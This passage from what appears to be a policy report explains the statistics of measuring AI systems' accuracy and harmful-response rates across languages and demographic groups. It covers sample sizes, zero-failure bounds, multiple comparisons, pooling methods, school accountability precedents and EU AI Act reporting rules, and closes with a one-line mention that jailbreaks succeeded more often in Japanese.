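| 90% and 80% accuracy | 200 |
| 90% and 85% accuracy | 680 |
| 2% and 1% failures | 2,300 |
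| 1% and 0.5% failures | 4,700 |

Rule A would let a company test each language with 100 questions. That is enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but a five-point gap, between 90% and 85%, would be statistically significant only about 19% of the time. Adding English questions helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited English questions, the evaluator would need about 400 in the weaker language to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap.

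The bottom rows of the table apply to safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the power of several public benchmarks to detect a halving of the harmful response rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it about 23% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, about 19%. Those figures are for comparing two models on the whole benchmark. Comparing two groups that each had a quarter of the prompts would have even less power.

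### What a test with no failures can prove

A good model may give no harmful responses at all in a small test, which leaves the evaluator without a rate to report. If the true harmful response rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

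With 100 requests, the limit is about 3%. A company that found no failures in 100 Yoruba requests could still have a chatbot that gives about 300 dangerous answers per 10,000 such requests.

A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur shows that a model with a harmful response rate of 1% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time, while a model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and argues that developers should state the upper limit on the harmful response rate that their test supports instead of reporting that they saw no harmful output. For 520 prompts without a failure, that limit is 0.57%.

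A regulator that wanted evidence of a failure rate below 0.1% would have to ask for about 3,000 prompts per group with no failures, or 72,000 prompts across the EU's 24 official languages. This 0.1% limit would apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other about three times as closely as they resemble real users' messages, although real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely than ordinary messages do.

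Finding no failures in either of two groups also reveals very little about the gap between them. If each group had no failures in 100 requests, the true rates could be 0.1% and 2.5%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem when comparing a model before and after extra training. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had made failures rarer. They propose altering the model so that it fails more often, measuring the altered model's failures, and extrapolating to the original. The method estimates how often one specified failure follows a given prompt, so testers still need a wide range of prompts. Outsiders who can see only the model's answers couldn't use it.

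One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way, and no number of clean results can disprove it. An evaluator who gets weapon instructions in Telugu has found a problem even if the Telugu sample is far too small to estimate a failure rate.

### False alarms when there are many groups

Suppose a regulator requires 90% accuracy in each of 24 languages, and a product achieves exactly that in every one. If the regulator tests each language separately at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one across all 24 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Comparing every language with every other would take 276 tests and produce about 14 false alarms on average.

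The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than about 0.2% of the time, which keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real gaps harder to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 85% and 90% would require about 1,340 cases per group instead of 680. Each added group makes gaps in the others a little harder to detect, which is a reason not to test all of the 1,680 combinations of traits counted earlier.

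A table of results misleads in the same way even when nobody runs a statistical test. If 24 groups of 100 cases each all have a true accuracy of 90%, each group's result has a standard error of 3 points. The highest and lowest of 24 such results typically lie about 3.9 standard errors apart, so the best group will score about 12 points more than the worst through chance alone. A reader would see something like 96% for one language and 84% for another, and would look for an explanation. With 1,000 cases per group, the gap due to chance would be under 4 points.

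Chance can also make a remedy look effective. Suppose the regulator orders the company to improve the language that scored lowest. Even if the company does nothing, that language will probably score close to 90% on the next test, because its first result was mostly bad luck.

### Why measures of inequality come out too high

Regulators may prefer a single number for how unequal a system's results are across groups, such as the difference between the best and worst groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures, including that difference, the ratio of the best result to the worst, and the variance of the group results. On average, all six overstate the real differences between groups because they also include differences that arise by chance.

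For the variance, they derived the exact size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

In the example of 24 equal groups, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance will average 3² = 9, so the groups will typically appear to differ by about 3 points. In simulations, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. As the number of groups rose, each group got smaller and the system looked more unequal. A company that compared 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that its product performed less equally across languages than across age groups, even if the real differences were the same size.

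The equation also gives a way to correct the measured variance, by subtracting the average squared standard error. If the 24 groups had a measured variance of 25 (a typical difference of 5 points), subtracting the average squared standard error of 9 would give a corrected variance of 16 (a typical difference of 4 points).

Evaluators often compute a confidence interval around the result by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test's own data and recalculating the measure each time. This resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data, so the interval needs a second correction. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true performance, which made the true variance between groups zero. In 1,000 trials, the ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained zero. With the second correction, they contained it more than 99% of the time.

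They then tried the method on a model that uses 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They measured its recall, the share of high earners it identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences by race and age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal recall. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

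### When translated prompts add power

An evaluator can get more out of a small test by giving both languages the same prompts. A hard question is usually hard in any language, so comparing each Hindi answer with its English counterpart removes much of the luck in which questions the test included. This is a paired comparison. Suppose the results are:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
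| **Right in English** | 82% | 8% |
| **Wrong in English** | 3% | 7% |

The model scores 90% in English and 85% in Hindi. Only the questions on which the two languages disagree affect the gap, which is 8% − 3% = 5 points. The variance of the difference on one question is the share of disagreements minus the squared gap:

(0.08 + 0.03) − 0.05² = 0.1075

With separate questions for each language, the variance would be 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, about twice as much as with translated questions. The evaluator therefore needs about 340 prompts translated from one language to the other, instead of 680 different prompts in each language. Pairing doesn't help if a model that answers a question correctly in English is no more likely to answer it correctly in Hindi, which could happen if poor translation changed the questions' meaning.

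In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the two models' results on each problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points.

Translated copies help much less with a model's average over all languages. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems, are 250 problems in ten languages. Miller found that treating them as 2,500 independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the shared problems gave 1.62, so the average was only about as precise as one from 700 independent questions. The 2,680 prompts in AIR-BENCH Live are likewise 670 prompts in four languages.

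### Variants of one prompt

The same problem affects tests within one language when the prompts are variants of each other. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance. If each source, such as a template, supplies m prompts and the results from one source have a correlation of ρ:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made from templates, which fix a problem's structure but vary its names and numbers. When the test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13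 unrelated ones. Confidence intervals that ignored this correlation contained the true score only 51% of the time.

In other tests, correlation between related tasks adds much less uncertainty. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.03 among programming tasks from the same software project, and showed that results from a handful of earlier systems were enough to predict the effect for a typical new system. A regulator could therefore ask companies to use earlier results to plan their tests.

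Speech tests have the same structure, since one person usually supplies many recordings. In the 2020 study of five speech recognisers, the 2,141 clips from white speakers came from 42 people. If clips from the same person had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the full set would give about as much information as 360 independent clips. Barocas and colleagues suggest statistical models that account for several recordings from the same speaker, though these rely on strong assumptions about the data.

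### Why repeated runs do not replace new prompts

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a developer can produce thousands of results from a short list of prompts. Repeating the prompts reduces only one of two sources of chance. If n prompts each get K answers:

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance between answers to one prompt / K) / n

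Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More repeats could never cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new questions shrinks both terms and has no such limit.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) includes results from 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. If a model failed 5% of the time, a reader who treated these answers as 9,000 independent cases would calculate a margin of error of about half a point. If each prompt either always or never caused a failure, the correct margin would be about 4.5 points. For a real model, the margin is somewhere between the two, depending on how consistent its answers to each prompt are.

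Repeats can still help catch rare failures. A prompt that causes a harmful answer 5% of the time will look safe in three runs about 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to make a model's answers most predictable, and warns that one to three runs per prompt can miss them. Repeats also work well with pairing. Wang estimates that averaging many answers to each HumanEval question would reduce the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from accuracy tests, so the gain in safety tests may differ.

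Anyone who reports a rate should therefore say whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model whose card reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, but readers cannot work out from the card what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

### What developers report

Statistical advice on testing language models has improved faster than practice. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, presented at the ICLR conference, says that evaluators often treat language models as if they always gave the same output, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

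The post also notes that when AI companies do draw error bars, the bars usually show one standard error. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For a score of 80% on 100 questions, it would run from 76% to 84%, while the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. A reader who mistook the bar for a 95% interval would think the test twice as precise as it was.

Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and cases. Developers already have both numbers for each group, and anyone could use them to calculate a Wilson interval for that group's rate.

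### Two opposite mistakes

Small samples can make chance variation look like discrimination, and they can also hide real problems. A rule might require 90% accuracy but allow each group to fall up to five points short. If a product's true accuracy were 90% for all 24 groups, and the company tested each group with 100 cases, at least one group would score below 85% about 62% of the time. Under the same test, a group with a true accuracy of 83% would pass about a third of the time.

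In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to fixed limits on the gap between groups because such limits treat a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They propose counting a gap as a violation only if it is too large to plausibly be due to chance, which adjusts the standard to the size of the group. For instance, if a system rejects 30% of all applicants, it would have to reject at least 6 people in a group of 10 before the difference counted as a violation.

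Requiring a statistically significant difference prevents false accusations, but it also makes it easier to mistake "no significant difference" for proof of equality. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before any result could count as a disadvantage. If the system rejected every member of a group of 34, the test would still find no significant difference.

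*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, has a less extreme case. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases under one set-up and in 1 of 72 under the plain one. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7, and was not statistically significant even before a correction for multiple comparisons. The data are compatible with both no difference and one of nearly 16 points. *PresenceBench* does not conclude that the first set-up was less safe, or that it was equally safe. But a company with similar figures for two languages could truthfully announce that it had found no significant gap.

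A rule that accepted a finding of no significant gap between groups would reward small tests, because the fewer cases a company collects, the less likely it is to detect a gap. A regulator can remove that incentive by requiring the company to show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a stated margin. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 90%, the company would need about 760 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than five points. With 100 cases per group, the interval would extend about eight points either side of the measured gap, so the company could not meet the five-point margin even if the two measured scores were identical.

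## Ways to measure and report small groups

The most reliable way to measure a small group more precisely is to test more cases from it. An evaluator who can't do that can use statistical methods that draw on data from other groups. These methods make estimates more accurate on average, but they can hide the groups that a system serves worst. A reporting rule must also specify what a company publishes about a group that is still too small to measure well. American schools have worked under such rules for more than twenty years.

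### Collecting more cases

Oversampling gives a group a larger share of the test than it has among users. Suppose a health chatbot has 97,000 conversations a year in English and 3,000 in Yoruba, and reviewers have time to mark 1,000 of them. A simple random sample would include about 30 in Yoruba. The evaluator could instead draw 500 from each language. If the chatbot answers well in 70% of the Yoruba conversations, the larger sample cuts the standard error for Yoruba from about 8 percentage points to 2.

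The plain average of these 1,000 results is 80%, which is too low because Yoruba supplies half the sample but only 3% of the conversations. To correct this, the evaluator weights each result by the number of conversations it represents, which is 194 for an English result (97,000 / 500) and 6 for a Yoruba one. The overall score is then 89.4%. Its standard error rises from about 1.0 to 1.3 points, a small loss of precision in exchange for a usable Yoruba result.

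The weights are correct only if the evaluator knows each conversation's chance of selection. Companies often review conversations because a user complained, and then nobody knows these chances. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated a similar problem with 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated. They made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value but did not remove the error.

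Cost limits oversampling too. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to run one language model through HELM, a large set of benchmarks. Human marking costs extra. Some groups also have too few cases to oversample. A product with 40 Yoruba conversations a year cannot supply 500, and extra recordings from the same few speakers add little information. If a language has only two qualified reviewers, marking more cases does not correct a mistake that both of them make.

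When human marking is scarce, evaluators can combine it with a model judge. The judge marks every conversation, people mark a random sample, and the evaluator corrects the judge's overall rate by its average error in that sample. If the judge flags harm in 4% of all Telugu conversations, but in the sample it flags 5% and people flag 8%, the corrected rate is 4% + (8% − 5%) = 7%. A poor judge can make the estimate worse than one from human marking alone, so newer versions of the method give the judge's marks less weight when they predict human marks poorly.

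### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves a group's measured rate towards the rate that other groups suggest, and moves it furthest when the group is small. Herlihy and colleagues derive a simple version:

pooled estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error)

Suppose a group of 25 cases scores 60%, the overall rate is 80%, and true group rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The evaluator can estimate this standard deviation from all the groups' results, after subtracting the variation due to chance. At the overall rate, the standard error for 25 cases is 8 points, so w, the weight on the group's own score, is 5² / (5² + 8²) = 0.28. The pooled estimate is 80 − 0.28 × 20, or about 74%. With 400 cases, the standard error would be 2 points and the pooled estimate about 63%.

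If true rates are rarely more than 10 points from 80%, a score of 60% on 25 cases is probably due in large part to bad luck. Over many such groups, pooling would cut the typical error from 8 points to about 4.

That average does not help a group whose true rate is 60%. Its pooled 95% interval would run from about 66% to 83%, which excludes the true rate, and the group would pass a rule that required 70%. The method assumes that groups served this badly are very rare, but they are the ones a regulator most needs to find. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) warn that such estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is.

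Pooling also lets a below-average school improve its estimate by reducing its number of cases, as Pustejovsky (2023) points out in *Stabilizing measures to reconcile accuracy and equity in performance measurement*. In the example above, cutting a group that scores 60% from 25 cases to 10 would raise its pooled estimate to 77%.

The intervals can miss the true value far too often when groups differ more than the model assumes. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested a standard pooling method on simulated school results. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time when the groups were similar and only 50% when they differed. Intervals from a method that borrowed information across groups more selectively contained it 93% of the time in both cases, though the estimates were less precise.

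### Structured regression

Simple pooling moves every group towards the same overall rate. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues instead borrows mainly from groups that share a trait. For Hispanic women over 80, it draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator measures each group's rate in the ordinary way and estimates its variance. Variance estimates from tiny groups are unreliable, so the method assumes the same variance per case everywhere and divides by the group's size.
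2. The evaluator describes each group with a list of features. For the diabetes patients there were 42 based on identity: one for each of the 32 combined groups and one for each single race, age band and gender. Seven more described things like earlier hospital visits.
3. A linear model predicts each group's rate as a constant plus the sum of its features, each multiplied by a coefficient. The fitting procedure, called lasso, chooses the coefficients that minimise

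   sum over groups of (predicted rate − measured rate)² / variance + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

4. The evaluator chooses λ by fitting the model to nine tenths of the data, checking it on the rest, and repeating this for each tenth. If λ is zero, the model returns the measured rates. If λ is very large, it gives every group the same rate.
5. Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow, because lasso deliberately accepts some bias. The method therefore refits the model many times on simulated data, with a milder penalty on the features that lasso rejected.

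To test this against known rates, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the rates in the full records. Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, with an improvement they call "particularly dramatic" for groups of at most 25. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Two simpler pooling methods did nearly as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to compute intervals for them.

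No method narrowed the intervals enough for the researchers to draw a conclusion about the measure that matters most here, the share of patients who needed extra care but whom the program overlooked.

Borrowing by trait can also mislead when the combined effect of two traits differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the face study by Buolamwini and Gebru, Face++ erred on 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. A model that gave the four groups equal weight and added the effects of gender and skin tone would estimate 27% for the women and 8% for the men. Structured regression includes a feature for each combined group to prevent this, but the penalty may remove that feature when the group is small.

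### Newer methods and their tests

SureMap works similarly but uses a formula instead of repeated data splits to set the amount of pooling. It was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes records and on a census dataset. On speech recordings, it did about as well as a simpler pooling method.

Khodak and colleagues also tested a way for customers of the same AI system to share results by group without sharing the underlying data. On US census data, with each state treated as a customer, it roughly halved the typical state's error compared with measuring each group separately. A regulator could encourage such sharing, because ten clinics that each have 20 Yoruba-speaking patients have more evidence about that group together than any one clinic has alone. But the tests left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, so they are weak evidence of how well the method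 works for the rarest groups.

Kawano and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, using Microsoft's phi-4 model on 9,324 questions of 34 types. With a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per type, measuring each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 points. Pooling alone barely reduced this error, but adding information about how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each type belonged to reduced it to 5.9 points. On the user ratings, the best method cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7 on the 100-point scale for the quarter of groups with the least data.

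The groups in these tests were types of task and conversation, not groups of people. Evaluators have records of how thousands of models performed on popular English benchmarks, but rarely have comparable records for Yoruba. The gains may therefore be smallest in languages where they are most needed.

### Four ways to report a small group

Suppose a chatbot answers 15 of 25 Yoruba questions correctly, and 63 of 75 in Hausa and Igbo. The published result would depend heavily on the rule:

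| Rule | Published result | How a company could avoid a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size of 30 | None for Yoruba | Test fewer than 30 cases |
| Every group with its interval | 60%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 77% | Test so few cases that the interval includes an acceptable rate |
| Merge small groups | 78% for "West African languages" | Merge a badly served group with better-served ones |
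| Precision of five points either side | About 60%, after roughly 370 cases | Stop offering the product in Yoruba |

A minimum group size is the easiest option to apply. New York City's rule on hiring tools, for example, lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Publishing every group's result with its uncertainty interval gives readers more information and lets them combine results from several companies or years. Of the four options, only a precision requirement forces a company to collect more data, but it is expensive and may lead companies to stop supporting languages with few speakers.

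Merging small groups gives a precise estimate, but the members of the merged group may have little in common. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) split the "Asian" category among physics students in the United States into 19 groups. The groups' estimated average scores before the course ranged from 35.1% to 50.9%.

### Minimum group sizes in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required American schools to meet test targets for all their pupils together and for groups such as Black pupils, pupils with disabilities and those learning English. A school failed if any group missed its target, but a group counted only if it was large enough, and each state chose its own minimum size. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) found that most states chose a minimum between 30 and 40 pupils, but the minimums ranged from 5 to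 100.

State exemptions for small racial groups left many children without a score broken out by race. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that this affected one child in five in Oklahoma, which exempted groups of 52 or fewer, and fewer than one in 100 in Maryland, where the exempt size was five.

The law's successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, left the number to the states. Nora Gordon, an economist, calculated the effect in Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light*, using enrolment in 26,710 elementary schools. If each grade counted separately, a minimum of 10 would leave out 11% of Black third graders and a minimum of 30 would leave out 39%. Combining grades or racial groups reduces the losses, as these shares of third graders left out at a minimum of 30 show:

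| Group | Each grade separately | Three grades combined | Four racial groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38.9% | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 26.5% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 76.1% | 55.5% | 37.0% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 76.8% | 51.7% | 15.2% |

A minimum group size for reporting affects the smallest groups most, and only merging them with others brings most of their pupils back into the reported results. But merged results don't show how Pacific Islanders in particular are doing. Oregon limited this loss of detail by using a merged group only where none of the separate groups was large enough to report.

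A minimum group size can also distort where help goes. Kelly and Forrow found in *Small Student Subgroups and Accountability* that two states mostly singled out middle schools for their results with disabled pupils. All grades in middle schools take the state tests, so these schools more often had enough disabled pupils with scores to meet the minimum. Elementary and high schools with equally poor results could be missed.

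Schools had a reason to keep groups below the minimum, as a commentary in Education Week (2005) warned soon after the law took effect. Some California schools that had missed their targets met them after changing pupils' recorded race, and at one school this left too few Black pupils for their scores to count. Some of the changes may have been honest corrections. Davidson and colleagues also cite research on schools that moved pupils into special education or delayed their enrolment so that their scores would not count. An AI company could keep a group below the minimum more easily, because it decides how many cases to test.

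Abolishing the minimum group size did not solve the problem in states that allowed for statistical uncertainty in small groups' results. Montana had no minimum, but a group passed if its confidence interval reached the target, so tiny groups could pass with few successful pupils. In Alaska, the reading target was 64%, but a group of 20 needed only 39% to pass. Louisiana made a similar allowance when judging improvement, and one New Orleans school was counted as improving although its success rate had fallen from 20% to 16.1%.

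Lowering the minimum group size made schools answerable for more groups. *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (All4Ed, 2018) reports that when Kentucky lowered its minimum from 25 pupils to 10, the share of elementary schools answerable for their Black pupils' results rose by about 15 percentage points. But counting a group's results does not guarantee better teaching. Davidson and colleagues cite a California study in which pupils later did worse at schools that risked failing because of groups barely above the minimum.

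Some states have tried partial pooling as an alternative. *Illuminating School Performance Measures* (Forrow, Gill and Starling, 2023) found that it could let Pennsylvania lower its minimum group size from 20 to 10 while making results more reliable. This would add at least one group at 61% of schools. The Fordham Institute notes that the study left out Native American and Pacific Islander pupils because those groups were too small even for pooling.

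Pooling also changes who gets help. In *Using Bayesian stabilization to improve reliability in performance measures in education*, Rosendahl, Starling and colleagues (2024) found that pooling would remove 17 of the 72 schools on New Jersey's list of lowest performers and add 16 others, leaving fewer small schools on the list. Some of the removed schools probably scored low by chance, but others may really have been among the worst, and the pooled results cannot show which.

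### When a small group identifies people

Privacy is the other reason for a minimum group size. If a company reports that a hiring tool rejected the only Roma applicant over 60, anyone who knows that person learns the outcome. A larger group offers no protection if everyone in it had the same result, because reporting that all 12 members were rejected reveals the outcome for each of them.

If a report leaves out a small group's result, readers can often work it out by subtraction. Suppose the company reports that the tool rejected 200 of 500 applicants, including 120 of the 300 people in group A and 77 of the 196 in group B, but withholds the result for the four people in group C. The remaining three rejections must belong to group C. To prevent this, the company would have to withhold a second figure, such as the result for group B. Protecting four people would then deprive the public of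 a fairly precise result for 196 others.

The minimum group size needed to protect privacy differs from the minimum needed for precision. Gordon cites federal guidance that treats ten pupils as enough to protect privacy, and concludes that the choice between 10 and 30 is about reliability. A regulator can address reliability without withholding any results by requiring an uncertainty interval. All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) records that Georgia used a minimum of 10 for its public report card and 15 for judging schools.

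Many AI tests pose no privacy risk. If evaluators write 25 harmful requests in Yoruba and send them to a chatbot, the results contain no information about any Yoruba speaker. A minimum group size for privacy should apply only to tests that use data about real people, such as patients or job applicants. Otherwise companies could cite privacy to withhold results that contain no personal information.

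### A rule with two levels

A regulator could require confirmatory tests for a few named groups, chosen by how much errors would harm them, and exploratory tables for the rest.

For a chatbot offered in 24 languages, the regulator might name four to compare with English. Before testing, it would set the measure and the largest acceptable gap, and require matched questions and reviewers who had shown that they mark consistently across languages. If accuracy is around 90%, ruling out a five-point gap takes about 760 cases per language, or 3,800 for all five languages, including English. The company would have to meet the limit using its measured rates, not pooled estimates, so that it could not benefit from a small sample.

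The company would test perhaps 100 cases in each of the other 19 languages and publish the number of cases, the number of errors and the interval. It could add a pooled estimate beside the measured rate, but not in place of it. The whole programme would take about 5,700 cases, compared with more than 18,000 if every language had a confirmatory test.

The exploratory tables would help the regulator choose which languages to name next. Each year, it might move the three lowest-scoring languages to the confirmatory level and test them on new cases. A language that scored well by chance could still be missed, so the regulator should also add one language at random and act on credible complaints.

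For some languages, the company will not find 760 suitable cases or enough qualified reviewers. The regulator could then require the company to tell users that nobody has established how well the product works in their language, and to investigate every reported dangerous answer.

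## What laws and voluntary commitments ask for today

Few rules in force in December 2026 require companies to publish AI results by group or language. New York City requires this for hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires it for content moderation on the largest online platforms. The other main instruments are postponed, voluntary or not yet law, and the United States is withdrawing some of the requirements it had. None of the instruments in the table sets a minimum number of cases for each group.

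| Instrument | Systems | Groups or languages named | What it asks for | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | High-risk systems | The people the system is meant for, with no list | Performance by group, "when appropriate" | Deployers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | High-risk systems | The people the system is meant for, with no list | Accuracy by group and overall | Authorities, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
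| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models | None | Model documentation and tests for severe risks | EU AI Office, partly customers | None for leaving the Code, but the Act's fines still apply |
| US draft guidance on medical devices | AI-enabled devices | Patient subgroups such as age, sex and race | Performance by subgroup | The regulator, and users through labelling | None |
| US health-software rule (ending) | Predictive tools in certified health records | No fixed list | Measures of validity and "fairness" | Hospitals and clinicians | Loss of certification |
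| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Tools that influence major decisions about people | None for test results | Notices, documentation and records | Deployers and consumers | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | The largest AI models | Languages the model supports | A list of them, without results | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill) | Large companies' automated decisions | Race, sex, age, disability and others, with combinations | "Differential performance" | Federal Trade Commission, in summary | Commission enforcement |
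| New Delhi commitments | Signatories' models | Under-represented languages and cultures | Better evaluations | Readers of voluntary reports | None |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act requires reporting by group only for high-risk systems. These include tools for hiring, lending, school admissions, policing and decisions on public benefits, as well as some AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

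Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. Under point (3)(b)(v), the instructions must include the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends it to be used, but only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers* gives the article's text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

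The Act does not define "appropriate", so the provider makes the first judgment and an authority may later disagree. Suppose a company sells software that scores recorded job interviews, and its tests show that the software transcribes applicants with Nigerian accents poorly and gives them lower scores. The company might decide that a breakdown by accent is not appropriate because it tested only 40 Nigerian speakers. Point (3)(b)(ii) would still require it to tell employers about "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy, because that duty is not limited to what is appropriate. But one sentence warning that strong accents reduce accuracy might be enough, and an employer could not tell from it whether the error rate was 8% or 40%.

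Because the requirement refers to intended use, a company that states its software is for native speakers of English can also argue that it owes no results for anyone else, even though employers will probably use the software on every applicant. Article 13 partly covers this too, since the instructions must describe foreseeable misuse that could threaten people's fundamental rights, but again a description without results would be enough.

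Annex IV, which lists what providers must include in the technical file they prepare for regulators, is stricter. It requires accuracy for specific groups alongside the overall figure, without the qualifier "when appropriate". The file must also contain dated and signed test reports and the metrics the provider used to look for potentially discriminatory effects. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to authorities on request. A regulator could therefore see results by group that the employer using the software never receives. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so often no outsider will read the file before the system goes on sale.

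Article 13 gives the public no right to see the instructions. Some may become public anyway, because Annex VIII, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems to upload electronic instructions to a public EU database. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control, where errors can be especially serious. Publication would help applicants and researchers, but it also gives a provider with bad results another reason to decide that a breakdown of those results is not appropriate.

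Some deployers will need disaggregated results to meet their own duties. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to each, taking account of the provider's instructions. A benefits office cannot do this well for disabled applicants if the instructions contain only an overall score.

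None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have their own later deadline. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore stay in use for years without any results by group in its instructions.

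After those dates, a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. But an authority would find it hard to fine a provider for omitting a breakdown while nobody has settled when one is appropriate.

Technical standards could settle when a breakdown of results is appropriate. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on transparency, accuracy and bias, and under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to comply. The drafters could treat a breakdown as appropriate whenever a trait might plausibly affect accuracy, and require the provider to explain any omission. Without a rule like this, two providers of similar hiring tools could reasonably disagree about whether to report a breakdown.

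### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. The Code includes a form for documenting a model's design, training data and energy use. Its safety chapter, which is for the most capable models, covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

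Neither the form nor the safety chapter requires developers to break down evaluation results by language or group, though the safety chapter does list discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that developers should consider. The lack of a breakdown is a significant omission for safety tests in particular, because the joint exercise led by Singapore found that jailbreaks against one model succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English.

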